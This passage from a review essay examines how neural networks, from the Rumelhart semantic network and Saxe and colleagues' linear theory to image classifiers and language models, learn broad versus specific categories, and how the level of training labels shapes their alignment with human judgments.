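They consider a network that already separates birds from fish but still represents canaries and robins almost alike. It is then trained on names for two birds and two fish, with each name appearing four times per epoch. When it learns to call one of the four an "animal", what it learns generalizes strongly to only one of the other three. "Bird" applies only to the two birds, which have similar representations, so learning the name for one helps with the other. "Canary" also generalizes to the robin, and the network has to unlearn that mistake.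 The easiest name to learn is therefore one that applies to all the items in a group with similar representations and to nothing else.

The argument depends on when naming begins. By the same reasoning, a network that started to learn names when it could only tell plants from animals would learn "animal" most easily, because all the animals would form one tight cluster. Rogers and McClelland point out that infants seem to tell basic categories apart before they begin to name things. So children can learn general distinctions before specific ones and still learn basic-level words first.

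The naming advantage also disappears when the representations become less precise. Rogers and McClelland trained a larger version of the network, with 21 kinds of plants and animals, and added random noise to its representations to simulate brain damage. The network activated basic names most strongly without noise, but superordinate names became stronger than basic ones when the noise was moderate to heavy. "Animal" is the right response for a large region of possible activity patterns, and "bird" for a smaller region inside it, so a small disturbance can push a canary's pattern out of the bird region but leave it in the animal region.

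People with semantic dementia, which gradually erodes knowledge of what things are, show the same reversal. They stop being able to tell a robin from a canary while still knowing that both are birds, and later they lose broader distinctions too. *Object categorization* (Rogers and Patterson, 2007) reports that healthy people showed the usual basic-level advantage when they categorized pictures, while patients with the disease did better with general categories. Stroke patients with language impairments, by contrast, tend to do worst with superordinate names.

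*A basic-level disadvantage for speeded category-verification* (Rogers, Watling and colleagues, 2005) reported that healthy people also show the reversal when they must answer before a short deadline. If a representation takes time to form, a half-formed one is like a damaged one, precise enough for "animal" but not yet for "bird". This extends the account beyond the Rumelhart network, which computes its answer in a single pass and so has no half-formed patterns. *Object Categorization* (Close and Pothos, 2012) explained the same reversals differently, by the principle that people prefer the simplest grouping of the items. The reversals alone therefore don't establish that human knowledge works like the network.

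### An equation for the order of learning

In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) simplified the Rumelhart network enough to solve for its whole course of learning. Their network has items as inputs, properties as outputs and one layer of units in between. It is linear, meaning each unit only adds up its weighted inputs. Adding a middle layer to a linear network doesn't let it compute anything new, but it does change how the network learns.

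What it learns depends on the table of which items have which properties. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, rewrites any such table as a sum of simple patterns called modes. Each mode pairs a contrast among the items, such as animals against plants, with the properties that go along with it, such as moving or having roots. A number called the singular value measures how much of the table the mode accounts for. Saxe and colleagues showed that the network learns each mode separately, according to the equation

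a(t) = s × e^(2st/τ) ÷ (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

Here a(t) is the strength of the mode in the network after t epochs, s is its singular value, a₀ is its small strength at the start and e is the base of natural logarithms. The constant τ equals 1/(Pλ), where P is the number of training examples and λ is the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights. The strength follows an S-shaped curve. It stays near zero for a long time, rises quickly and levels off at s. The time it takes is approximately

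t ≈ (τ/s) × ln(s/ε)

where ε is a small number that sets both the starting strength and how close to s the mode must come to count as learned. The logarithm changes slowly, so the learning time is roughly inversely proportional to the singular value.

This formula applies to the eight-kind example of collies, terriers and other animals and vehicles. The squared singular value of a contrast equals a collie's total similarity to the items on its own side of the contrast minus its total similarity to those on the other side, where similarity is the number of shared features. A collie shares six features with itself, five with a terrier, one with each of the two cats and none with any vehicle. The animal–vehicle contrast therefore gives 6 + 5 + 1 + 1 − 0 = 13, the dog–cat contrast gives 6 + 5 − 1 − 1 = 9, and the collie–terrier contrast gives 6 − 5 = 1.

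| Contrast | Singular value | Relative learning time | Category utility of one category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superordinate (animals, vehicles) | √13 ≈ 3.6 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Basic (dogs, cats) | 3 | 1.2 | 0.97 |
| Subordinate (collies, terriers) | 1 | 3.6 | 0.55 |

The network learns the superordinate contrast between animals and vehicles first, although category utility is highest at the basic level. So the most informative level and the first level learned can differ in the same data. The superordinate contrast is strong because it draws on the features specific to dogs and cats as well as the one that all animals share. Classifying something as an animal is enough to rule out every feature of cars and buses.

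Saxe and colleagues divide the table by the number of items in one part of their paper, leave it unscaled in another, and multiply it by 0.7 times the number of items in a simulation. Scaling multiplies every singular value by the same factor, so their ratios stay the same. The logarithm changes the relative times slightly, and with the starting strength from the simulation, 0.0001, they are 1, 1.2 and 3.2.

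The first two stages overlap because their times, 1 and 1.2, are so close. When the network has learned 90% of the animal–vehicle contrast, it has learned 56% of the dog–cat contrast but less than 1% of the collie–terrier contrast. For a long time afterward, the network separates dogs from cats but not collies from terriers, and it predicts the feature unique to collies at half strength for terriers. Saxe and colleagues compare such temporary errors to children's false beliefs, such as that worms have bones. In their example, a network partway through training predicts that salmon can fly.

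Without the middle layer, the order almost disappears. The learning time is then τ × ln(s/ε), with no division by s, so the network learns the three levels of the eight-kind example in times within about 12% of one another. Progressive differentiation in this theory therefore depends on both the hierarchy in the data and having at least two layers of weights.

### Can a middle level come first?

The theory also includes a measure of how easily a network can pick out a single category, which Saxe and colleagues call category coherence. They imagine a large table that is mostly random, in which a few items share a few features more often than chance. Its coherence is

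C = (p − q)² ÷ (q(1 − q)) × (K_o × K_f) ÷ √(N_o × N_f)

The category has K_o of the N_o items and K_f of the N_f features. An item in the category has each of the category's features with probability p, and q is the probability everywhere else in the table. A linear network does not learn the category if C is 1 or less. Above 1, it learns the category more accurately as C rises. Networks therefore learn a category better if it is large, has many features and stands out clearly from the rest. For a category of 40 items and 40 features among 1,000 items and 1,600 features, C is only 1.26 when the first fraction in the formula equals 1. Saxe and colleagues say that a network can easily learn this category, but "easily" is too strong, because their formula implies a correlation below 0.5 between the learned category and the true one.

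For nested categories, they define coherence as the singular value of the contrast. They generate data from branching hierarchies, in which items with a more recent common ancestor are always more similar. In these hierarchies, the superordinate level is always the most coherent. To make the basic level more coherent, they have to make the basic categories opposites in some respects, so that their members' features are negatively correlated. This weakens the superordinate contrast and strengthens the basic one.

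That requirement is demanding. In a regularly branching taxonomy, their formula puts the basic contrast first only if members of different basic categories within a superordinate are less similar to each other than to members of other superordinates, so that a dog is less like a cat than like a car. One could construct such data, but they would give little reason to group dogs with cats. The theory is much better at explaining why broad distinctions come first than at explaining a basic-level advantage in learning. The argument about learning names after basic categories have separated is a more convincing explanation of that advantage.

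The results also depend on which features go into the table. Saxe and colleagues took a small table of features for a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, and added one feature that only the canary and the rose have, such as bright color. The two broadest modes hardly changed, but the finer ones now divided the items differently. The salmon moved from a bird–fish contrast to a contrast between bright and dull things, although its own features had stayed the same.

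### Image classifiers

The exact solution requires small adjustments, very small random initial weights, and essentially uncorrelated inputs. Saxe and colleagues say that it does not describe a network that already has substantial knowledge, so it does not apply to most cases in which engineers retrain an existing model for a new task. Real networks are also nonlinear, and Saxe and colleagues mention that some abilities, including context-dependent computation, require nonlinear processing.

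The assumption that inputs are uncorrelated matters most for image classifiers. Researchers usually train and test these on ImageNet, a large set of photographs sorted into a thousand classes. The labels contain no hierarchy, because the target output for a collie is as different from that for a terrier as from that for a school bus. If a classifier still learns broad categories first, the cause must be that photographs of similar things look alike, which the assumption ignores. The equation can therefore suggest what to expect from a classifier but cannot predict the timing of its learning.

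Classifiers appear to learn broad categories first. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) tracked the mistakes of AlexNet, one of the first successful deep image classifiers. After one epoch, most of its confusions were already between classes in the same major group, such as natural objects. Units in the early layers settled within the first two epochs, while those in deeper layers took longer.

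*Hypernym Bias* (2025) measured the timing more precisely in ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. It grouped ImageNet classes using WordNet, a database of English words linked by "is a kind of", and counted the epochs the network needed to reach 95% relative accuracy (presumably 95% of its final accuracy) on those groups. For comparison, it also sorted the classes at random into the same number of groups. The results for animal photographs were as follows.

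| Number of groups | Epochs, WordNet groups | Epochs, random groups | Random ÷ WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 46 | 7.7 |
| 3 | 12 | 96 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 13 | 105 | 8.1 |
| 7 | 20 | 109 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 25 | 114 | 4.6 |
| 18 | 48 | 114 | 2.4 |

The random groups control for the difficulty of the task. Guessing is right more often with two groups than with eighteen, so early success with two groups might only mean that the task is easier. But two random groups took almost eight times as long to learn as two WordNet groups, which shows that the network learns distinctions that follow the taxonomy before it learns arbitrary ones. Beyond four groups, the advantage of WordNet groups shrinks, to a factor of about 2.4 with eighteen.

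These numbers show no sign of an early middle level, since the learning time for WordNet groups rises steadily from two groups to eighteen. But the study varied the number of groups and did not compare named levels such as animal, dog and collie, so it does not show exactly when the human basic level emerges. The number of groups and their level also have separate effects. On the whole of ImageNet, 72 WordNet groups took only 31 epochs, fewer than the 18 groups of animals took. Animals may be harder to tell from one another than from furniture. The 72 groups also varied in size, and high accuracy on a few large groups can make the total score rise sooner.

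Both ResNet-50 and the smaller ResNet-18 took 31 epochs to learn the 72 WordNet groups, so the size of a network doesn't seem to have much effect on how early it learns broad groups, at least between these two. On random groups, ResNet-50 needed 114 epochs and ResNet-18 needed 88.

Networks can also develop broad and narrow groupings without any labels. In *HEX* (2024), networks learned from photographs alone, some by treating altered copies of a photograph as the same. As training progressed, their representations could be used to identify both broad and specific categories more accurately. The paper did not establish which kind the networks learned first. Doing so would require comparing when each improved.

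### Language models

There is much less evidence about how language models learn taxonomies like animal, dog and collie. *ExpertLens* (2025) examined Pythia, a family of language models with publicly available checkpoints, which are copies saved at successive points in training. In the largest version, the internal features for "animal" overlapped more with those for "dog" and other animals than with those for randomly assigned words. This pattern became stable around the checkpoint labeled 4k, and results for smaller versions were similar. The finding indicates when the hierarchy was in place, but not whether its general or specific levels formed first. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) studies how finished models encode such hierarchies and leaves their development during training to future work.

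More is known about grammatical categories. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applied the idea of singular values to statistics on which words follow which contexts. In a simplified collection of children's stories, combining the strongest modes separated broad classes such as verbs, and adding weaker modes divided these classes further, for instance by tense. The paper also found that models learn the broader categories faster, as the linear theory would predict.

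*Humans and transformer LMs* (2026) tracked the order of learning directly. Models first learned whether a verb takes an object, within about the first 100 training steps. They then learned finer classes of verbs, and learned dependencies in relative clauses only after about 1,000 steps. The order was the same in every training run. The kind of data and the objective stayed the same throughout, so a change in task can't explain the order. The result shows that models learn abstract patterns early, but not that they learn a taxonomy from the top down, because relative clauses are not a subordinate level of transitivity.

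An invented language can separate general from specific categories more clearly. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) used one with four general word categories, each divided into narrower categories. A learner that starts from general patterns should at first treat all words in a general category alike and apply rules too broadly. A cautious learner should start with the narrowest categories and discover only later what they have in common. The paper concludes that transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, generalize from the most abstract patterns. The Rumelhart network learns in the same order, also on a task with a true hierarchy. The invented language is much simpler than English, however.

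Structure that appears early in training can fade later. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) trained small models on invented languages and regularly measured how closely the similarities among their representations matched the words' semantic categories. In a language with fixed sentence templates, the match was close early in training, then faded as the models moved toward separate representations for individual outcomes. In a language with tree-structured sentences, the match peaked later, and faint traces of the categories remained at the end. The paper suggests that the tree structure is harder to learn and weakly favors organizing representations by category, especially in narrow models, which have less room for fine distinctions.

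This fading does not occur in the linear theory, because the strength of a contrast can only increase in its equation. If larger models also show the fading, a network could learn a broad category first and still represent it only weakly at the end of training.

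## What the level of the training labels does to a network

Networks learn broad distinctions before narrow ones even when their labels contain no hierarchy. Researchers can also train networks of the same design on the same photographs with different levels of label, such as "collie", "dog" or "animal" for a photograph of a collie, and compare the resulting representations.

These experiments test whether one level works best as a training target, which would be a fifth way for a level to be privileged. "Best" can mean that the trained network classifies more pictures correctly, is more robust to distortion, or has representations that better match people's judgments of similarity. A level that does well on one of these measures may do badly on another.

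The standard ImageNet labels are unusually specific. Ahn, Zelinsky and Lupyan (2021) point out in *Use of superordinate labels yields more robust and human-like visual representations* that most of the 1,000 classes are subordinate. These include 120 breeds of dog, but a network trained on them never receives the label "dog".

### Basic-level labels as a first stage

In *Basic Level Categorization Facilitates Visual Object Recognition*, Wang and Cottrell (2015) tried to imitate children, who by their reading of the evidence learn basic categories first. They trained AlexNet on 308 basic-level categories, chosen by hand with help from online workers, and then on the usual 1,000 classes. They measured top-5 accuracy, the share of pictures whose correct class is among the five classes the network ranks highest.

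| Training before the final stage on 1,000 classes | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 80.13% |
| The same 1,000 classes | 81.16% |
| 305 randomly chosen categories | 81.17% |
| 308 basic-level categories, new output weights | 81.48% |
| 308 basic-level categories, output weights copied | 82.14% |

The basic-level stage raised accuracy by two percentage points, but half of that came from longer training, since a first stage on the same 1,000 classes added one point. Basic-level labels added only another 0.3 points when the output layer started afresh in the second stage. The remaining 0.7 came from copying weights. Each of the 118 dog classes started the second stage with the output weights learned for "dog", so the network began with all the breeds grouped together. The paper gives one figure per condition and no spread across repeated runs, so a difference of 0.3 points could easily be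 chance.

Eight years later, Jinsi, Henderson and Tarr (2023), in *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning*, also took infants as their model, but changed the photographs instead of the labels. They trained ResNet-50 networks on ecoset, which has photographs in more than 500 basic-level categories. For some networks, they blurred the pictures at first and reduced the blur over 50 epochs, much as an infant's eyesight sharpens. With grayscale pictures, early blur improved accuracy on the basic-level categories, and the benefit carried over when they retrained the networks on ImageNet, for both its basic and its subordinate classes. There was almost no benefit with color pictures, and the benefit was less apparent when they used a learning-rate schedule. All the networks in the blur comparison had the same basic-level labels before the retraining,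 so the experiment shows that coarse visual detail can help a network learn such categories, but doesn't test whether those categories are better to learn than others.

### Basic-level labels and human similarity judgments

A network scores higher on ImageNet if it can tell breeds apart, which favors specific labels. *Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels* (Peterson, Soulos and colleagues, 2018) instead compared networks with people, using the same 308 basic-level categories and the image classifier InceptionV3. People had rated the similarity of all 7,140 pairs of 120 images from 0 to 10, and the researchers calculated how much of the variation in these ratings each network's representations could explain.

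A network trained only on the basic-level classes explained 57% of the variation, compared with 38% for one trained only on the 1,000 subordinate classes. Basic-level training also grouped dog breeds into one tight cluster, whereas subordinate training left them in several. It also separated natural things from artificial ones, although the labels didn't mark that distinction.

Two other networks received both kinds of label. One learned subordinate labels first, with basic ones added later, and also reached 57%. The other learned basic labels first, with subordinate ones added later, as a child might learn "dog" and then "poodle", and reached only 41%.

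These figures probably overstate the effect of the labels. Peterson and colleagues trained the basic-level network themselves but downloaded the subordinate one already trained, so the two may differ in more than their labels. They also mention that an earlier network, trained only on subordinate labels, had matched people about as well as their basic-level network did, so subordinate labels don't always lead to a poor match.

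The same networks also took a version of the test in which people learn a new word from pictures of Dalmatians. Peterson and colleagues made the chance of extending the word to a new picture proportional to

e^(−n × d)

where d is the distance in the representation between the new picture and the average of the examples, and n is the number of examples. After one Dalmatian, the network trained only on subordinate labels hardly extended the word to other dogs, whereas the networks with basic-level labels did so much more readily, like people. This preference came from the training. The networks also extended the word less after three Dalmatians, as people do, but mostly because of the formula, in which a larger n makes the same distance count for more. Without n, the networks extended the word to other dogs more than people do after three Dalmatians.

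Basic-level labels did better than narrower ones, but neither of these label experiments included superordinate labels, so the advantage could have come from the labels being basic or simply from their being broader.

### Superordinate labels do as well or better

Ahn and colleagues distinguished between these explanations by comparing 30 basic categories, such as banana and van, with the 10 superordinate categories that contain them, such as fruit and vehicle. They trained small networks on the same photographs with basic labels only, superordinate labels only, basic labels followed by superordinate labels, or the reverse.

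The network that learned superordinate labels first and basic ones second was the most robust to added blur and noise. It also relied most on shape. When a picture combined the outline of one object with the texture of another, people would go by the outline. When this network's basic-level answer matched one of the two objects, it matched the outline 59% of the time. The network trained in the opposite order went by the outline 55% of the time, and those trained with only one kind of label did so less than half the time.

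To test similarity judgments, 51 people each picked the odd one out from sets of three objects. For sets such as lemon, orange and minivan, where the superordinate categories make the answer obvious, networks with any superordinate training predicted about 90% of people's choices, compared with 87% for networks trained only on basic labels. When all three objects came from different superordinate categories, training only on superordinate labels gave 63% and training only on basic labels gave 59%. For sets within one superordinate category, such as lemon, orange and banana, superordinate labels alone gave 59% and basic labels alone 56%, though one would expect basic labels to help there. This last difference was not statistically significant.

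Networks trained only on superordinate labels also learned much of the basic-level structure. Ahn and colleagues froze each trained network and fitted a simple classifier to its representations. The classifier identified the correct basic category for 80% of pictures when the network had been trained only on superordinate labels, and for 87% when it had been trained on basic ones. A network has to recognize both bananas and lemons to classify them as fruit, so it may learn to represent them separately without separate labels.

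Comparisons with the brain were less clear. The team used data from three people who had viewed pictures of the same categories while functional MRI measured their brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. The correlation with brain activity averaged 0.54 for networks trained on superordinate labels and then basic ones, 0.50 for basic labels alone and 0.42 for superordinate labels alone. Only the difference between 0.54 and 0.42 was significant.

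In a further test, the team replaced the real superordinate categories with random mixtures, such as a class of flutes, lemons and lions, and then trained the network on basic labels as before. This network was sometimes as robust as the one that started with real superordinate categories, and it also matched brain activity well. The benefit of a broad first stage therefore doesn't seem to depend on learning a true taxonomy. A likely explanation is that flutes, lemons and lions have nothing visible in common, so the network has to learn to recognize each of them to classify the mixture. Ahn and colleagues concluded that coarser labels have a general advantage, which earlier studies had mistaken for an advantage of the basic level. However, their networks were small, with about a million adjustable weights, and learned only 30 categories.

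### Eight classes against a thousand

In May 2026, a much larger experiment went further in the same direction. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, trained hundreds of networks on ImageNet photographs with between 2 and 64 classes, and compared them with networks trained on the usual 1,000. They did not take their main set of classes from a taxonomy, but built it as follows:

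1. They ran every photograph through a network that was already trained, such as CLIP, which learned to match photographs with captions, and recorded the vector for each.
2. They found the direction along which the vectors vary most, called the first principal component, and split the photographs at the median along it. This gave two classes of equal size.
3. They split all the photographs again at the median of the next component, which gave four classes, and so on. Three splits give eight classes and six give 64.

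The trained network supplied only the labels, and the new networks started from random weights. With CLIP as the source, the first component separates natural objects from artifacts, and the second separates large cats from fruit on branches. The resulting classes have no ordinary names. Because each photograph is labeled separately, two photographs of collies can end up in different classes. A label from a set of eight carries at most three bits of information, compared with almost ten for a label from a set of 1,000.

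To compare the networks with brains and people, Mehta and Bonner measured representational alignment, the degree to which the same items are similar in two systems. For each pair of pictures, they calculated the difference between the network's two responses as one minus their correlation. They did the same for a brain region's responses, then ranked the pairs by difference in each system and scored how closely the two rankings matched. A score of 1 would mean identical rankings. For each network, they used the layer that scored best on a separate set of pictures.

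The human brain data were functional MRI recordings from eight people viewing natural scenes. The macaque data came from electrodes in the visual cortex of two animals viewing more than 22,000 pictures of objects. In the higher visual areas of both species, networks trained on as few as eight classes aligned with the recordings at least as well as the 1,000-class network did. Training made little difference in early visual areas, and an untrained network scored highest in the macaque primary visual cortex.

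The behavioral data came from THINGS, a database of photographs of 1,854 object concepts such as gorilla, engine and asparagus. More than 12,000 people made about 4.7 million odd-one-out choices among these objects, and other researchers condensed the choices into 66 numbers per concept. The networks with eight classes matched these data clearly better than the 1,000-class network did. The eight-class network was closer to people for 82% of the concepts and, on average, within each of ten broad groups of concepts. It also scored higher than every ready-made model in the comparison, including CLIP and DINOv3, which learned from far more images. Mehta and Bonner did not test that last difference statistically, and the comparison included no models tuned to human judgments.

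The result held for three other types of network, including ResNet-50, and when the labels came from other source networks. One of these was DINOv3, which learns from images without labels or captions, so the advantage doesn't depend on knowledge of language in the source network. Several controls narrow down the cause:

- Labels based on raw pixels, which reflect properties such as brightness and contrast, gave worse alignment with higher visual areas than no training at all. Having few classes is therefore not enough.
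- Eight handmade classes worked nearly as well as those from CLIP. They combined three distinctions: natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. The network trained on them matched the 1,000-class network on human brain data and beat it on human similarity.
- Networks trained on coarse labels for only 10,000 photographs, about 1% of the training set, were closer to human similarity judgments than the 1,000-class network trained on all of them.
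- Keeping only the main components of the 1,000-class network's representation did not reproduce the advantage. The coarse labels had changed how the network organized pictures, and had not merely removed detail.

Two differences may explain why the random mixtures in the study by Ahn and colleagues succeeded and pixel-based labels failed. A network has to recognize both flutes and lemons to put them in the same class, but it can sort pictures by brightness without recognizing anything in them. The networks that began with random mixtures also went on to learn real categories.

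Networks trained on broad classes did less well by comparison under a more flexible measure of the match with brain activity. When Mehta and Bonner let a statistical model reweight each network's features to predict the brain responses, networks with eight classes came close to the 1,000-class network, but it took 32 classes to equal it. The 1,000-class network thus contains much of the same information as the networks trained on broad classes, but gives the broad distinctions less weight.

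### How much can these scores reveal about fine distinctions?

Alignment scores of this kind mostly reflect broad differences. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) reduced a network's representation to fewer than ten dimensions with little effect on its similarity to the human brain. A network could therefore score well on brain alignment even if it could not tell a collie from a terrier.

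The THINGS comparison has a similar bias. Of the 1,854 concepts, 205 are living things, so only about 1.2% of all pairs are two living things. A network that represented all animals and plants the same way would lose little on the overall score as long as it kept them apart from tools and vehicles. The results for separate groups don't remove this bias, because Mehta and Bonner compared each concept with all 1,853 others, and for a gorilla, only 11% of those are living things. They also averaged each network's responses over all the photographs of a concept, which removes any differences among individual gorillas. Mehta and Bonner acknowledge that people must learn more than a handful of broad distinctions to recognize things as finely as they do.

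### The missing few hundred classes

The experiment also skips the range where a basic-level advantage would appear. Its main series has 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 1,000 classes, but Wang and Cottrell found 308 basic-level categories in ImageNet, and ecoset has more than 500. Eight classes beat 1,000 on human similarity, but 300 could be better than either, or similarity could decline steadily from 64 classes to 1,000. Mehta and Bonner did not test whether the coarse networks differed from one another, so the results don't establish an optimum below 64 classes either.

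Their series of labels from WordNet comes closest to a test with real taxonomic categories, but it has only 2, 3, 4, 10, 20 and 57 classes. Alignment rose with the number of classes. Networks trained with 10 or more classes beat the 1,000-class network on human similarity, but only the 57-class network beat it on human brain data. Since that was the largest label set in the series, more classes might have improved the brain result further. The researchers trained only one network for each label set. They also cut the taxonomy at a fixed depth, which doesn't correspond to a psychological level. In the ImageNet tree that Wang and Cottrell used, "wolf" is at height 2, "dog" at 5 and "fish" at 9, so no single cut would give all three.

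Evidence on basic-level labels is sparse and mixed. Peterson and colleagues found that networks trained on 308 basic-level classes matched human similarity judgments better than networks trained on 1,000 subordinate classes, but they had no coarser labels for comparison. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, found that networks trained on ecoset, which has basic-level labels, matched human similarity judgments poorly. Ecoset differs from ImageNet in its photographs as well as its labels, so that result doesn't isolate the effect of basic-level labels.

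A direct test of whether the basic level is a privileged training target would use the same photographs and the same training with 64, 128, 256 and 512 classes, and with the 308 basic-level categories. It would also need 308 categories that are not basic-level, because a good result could otherwise come from the number of classes rather than their level. If results peaked at the basic-level categories but not at the other 308, that would be good evidence that the basic level is privileged.

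### Teaching a network several levels of similarity

Training on coarse labels brings out broad distinctions but discards the specific labels. Muttenthaler and colleagues instead started with networks that had already learned fine distinctions and adjusted the similarities among their representations. They first fitted a large vision model, the "teacher," to the odd-one-out choices in THINGS. The teacher then made similar judgments about sets of three ImageNet photographs. These judgments form the AligNet dataset, and the researchers retrained other networks to reproduce them.

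The Levels dataset tests different levels separately, using new odd-one-out choices collected from people. Some sets contain things from broadly different categories, some require subtle distinctions within one category, and some test the boundary between categories. The figures below show how often networks agreed with the majority of people, where guessing would give 33%.

| Type of comparison | Networks before retraining | After retraining | Agreement among people |
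|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Category boundaries | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The networks can score higher than the level of agreement among people because the researchers scored them against the majority answer, and individuals often differ from it. Ordinary classifiers already did well on category boundaries, which is what their training rewards. They were weakest on broad comparisons, where one was barely better than guessing. In that classifier, lizards were close to some plants and fruits with similar colors, textures or backgrounds. After retraining, lizards were closer to other animals. More generally, pictures from the same basic category moved closer together, those from the same superordinate category moved somewhat closer, and those from different superordinate categories moved apart.

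These results support part of the case for coarse labels. Standard training leaves broad relations poorly organized, and correcting them brings a network much closer to human judgments. But people also agree about similarities within a category, and training on a few coarse labels does little to make a network learn them. Mehta and Bonner did not test their networks on Levels, where comparisons within categories would show how much of this finer structure the networks had lost.

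Improving the broad relations need not harm recognition of specific kinds. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested four networks on ten datasets, including ones with different kinds of birds and flowers, using one labeled example per class. Retraining improved accuracy in 32 of the 40 cases.

### When finer labels help

If the goal is accurate classification rather than human-like similarity, there are good reasons to train with finer labels, even when the task requires only broad ones. Hong, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?*, illustrate this with cats and dogs. Most pictures contain a common feature, such as the shape of the ears, that is enough to tell the two apart. A network trained only with the labels "cat" and "dog" can learn that feature and largely ignore the rest. It then fails on hard pictures that lack the feature, such as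 a close-up of fur.

Breed labels keep a network from relying only on features that are common across breeds. If the 118 dog classes in ImageNet were equally common, a feature found only in collies would appear in less than 1% of dog pictures, so a network learning "dog" could ignore it with little loss of accuracy. But the same feature appears in nearly every picture labeled "collie", and the network needs it to separate collies from other breeds. *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* (2023) also reports that when the common feature is weak, irrelevant patterns easily cause errors in a network that lacks these breed-specific features.

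Hong and colleagues proved a version of this argument for a simple two-layer network. In their model, an image consists of many patches. Some show a feature common to the broad class, some show a feature specific to the subclass, and the rest are noise. Hard images lack the common feature and contain faint traces of the wrong class. As the number of dimensions in each patch grows, the error on easy images shrinks toward zero whether the labels are coarse or fine. On hard images, it shrinks toward zero only with fine labels, and a network trained on coarse labels still gets a substantial share of them wrong.

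The proof assumes that the labels contain no mistakes, that training and test images are of the same kind, and that every subclass has its own visible feature. Dividing dog photos by the weekday they were taken would produce more classes but no useful features. The theory therefore supports finer labels only when they follow real differences in appearance.

Hong and colleagues also trained a network on ImageNet21k, a larger version of ImageNet, with labels from different levels of WordNet. The more classes this first stage included, the more accurate the network was after further training on the usual 1,000 classes. This result agrees with the theory but does not test it closely, because the proof concerns a final task with only two broad classes. Many of the 1,000 classes are specific, so a first stage with very broad labels leaves out distinctions that the final task requires.

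Training in stages could combine the advantages of coarse and fine labels, but the best order is uncertain. Mehta and Bonner suggest starting with coarse labels and adding finer ones later, which made networks most robust in Ahn and colleagues' experiments. But in Peterson and colleagues' work, the network that started with the finer labels came closer to human similarity judgments.

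## How accurately trained vision models recognize each level

A trained network could still privilege one level by recognizing that level's categories most accurately. For example, it might be better at telling which pictures show dogs than which show animals or collies. That would be the closest counterpart to the faster recognition that Rosch and colleagues found in people. Whether a network shows this advantage depends largely on the test.

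One obvious way to compare the levels guarantees that accuracy will be at least as high at the superordinate level as at the others. An ImageNet classifier gives one specific class for each photograph, and a researcher can broaden that answer by moving up the tree from "collie" to "dog" to "animal". Accuracy can't fall at any step, because every correct "collie" becomes a correct "dog", and some mistakes become correct too, such as a collie labeled "terrier". Even random guesses become more accurate at broader levels. In the eight-kind example, they match the kind 12.5% of the time, the basic category 25% and the superordinate category 50%.

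Researchers can correct for guessing with

corrected accuracy = (accuracy − guessing rate) ÷ (1 − guessing rate)

which gives 0 for a guesser and 1 for a perfect classifier. Suppose a classifier labels collies "collie" 60% of the time, "terrier" 30%, as some kind of cat 2% and as some kind of vehicle 8%. Its accuracy rises from 60% to 90% to 92% on the way up the tree, but its corrected accuracy is 0.54 for the kind, 0.87 for "dog" and 0.84 for "animal". The correction removes the guarantee, but all three figures still come from a single answer at the lowest level. A fairer comparison asks a separate question at each level.

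### The same distractors at two levels

In most rapid experiments with people, the pictures that participants had to reject changed with the level. *Explaining the Timing of Natural Scene Understanding with a Computational Model* (Sofer, Crouzet and Serre, 2015) kept those pictures the same across levels and used a computer model to predict which level people would recognize best.

The model reduced each photograph to 512 numbers that recorded the strength of edges at several sizes and angles in each part of the picture. Sofer and colleagues trained simple classifiers on these numbers for each task, such as separating natural from man-made scenes. They defined a picture's discriminability as how often the classifiers sorted it correctly when they had not been trained on it. Pictures near the boundary between two categories score low. The model had no information about taxonomies or the meanings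 of words.

Discriminability predicted human performance reasonably well. Across 14 tasks from an earlier study, people needed less viewing time for the tasks that were easier for the model (a correlation of −0.57). In a new experiment, eight people judged whether scenes were natural or man-made after seeing each for 7 milliseconds. They became more accurate and slightly faster as discriminability rose through five levels, and their response times fell by about 4 milliseconds per level.

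Sofer and colleagues then looked for pictures that would reverse the superordinate advantage. They ran the model on all 350 combinations of three natural categories out of five and three man-made categories out of seven. They picked one combination in which "man-made" was easier for the model to detect than "forest", and another in which "forest" was easier. In both tasks, people had to reject the same natural scenes. Twelve people saw each combination and had half a second to respond. The table gives their sensitivity, which measures how well they told targets from distractors and is zero when they could not tell them apart.

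| Natural scenes to reject | Man-made scenes | Sensitivity, "man-made" | Sensitivity, "forest" | Response time, "man-made" | Response time, "forest" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaches, fields, coral reefs | Alleys, streets, skyscrapers | 2.31 | 1.44 | 356 ms | 364 ms |
| Beaches, icebergs, deserts | Alleys, amphitheaters, highways | 1.85 | 2.28 | 376 ms | 357 ms |

People did better at the superordinate level on both measures with the first set of pictures, but did better at the basic level with the second. An advantage found with one set of images therefore doesn't show that recognition always favors that level. Sofer and colleagues suggest that the superordinate level usually has the advantage because broad categories tend to be easier to tell apart by eye.

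The experiment shows that a reversal can happen, but not how often, because the researchers chose the most extreme combinations. They dropped a third task, detecting mountains, because people had traded speed for accuracy differently on that task. They treated "forest" as basic because of its place in the taxonomy, without measuring whether people prefer that name.

The choice of wrong options has a large effect on current networks' accuracy too. In *The LLM Bottleneck*, Tan, Qing and Gong (2025) tested vision-language models, which train on images and text together, with about a million four-choice questions. Each question asked for a picture's category at one level, such as the order a bird belongs to, and all four options came from that level. The three wrong options were the labels that another network rated most similar to the picture. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with about seven billion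 weights, chose the right bird species 66% of the time, compared with 97% when the wrong options were random. For plant species, the figures were 42% and 94%.

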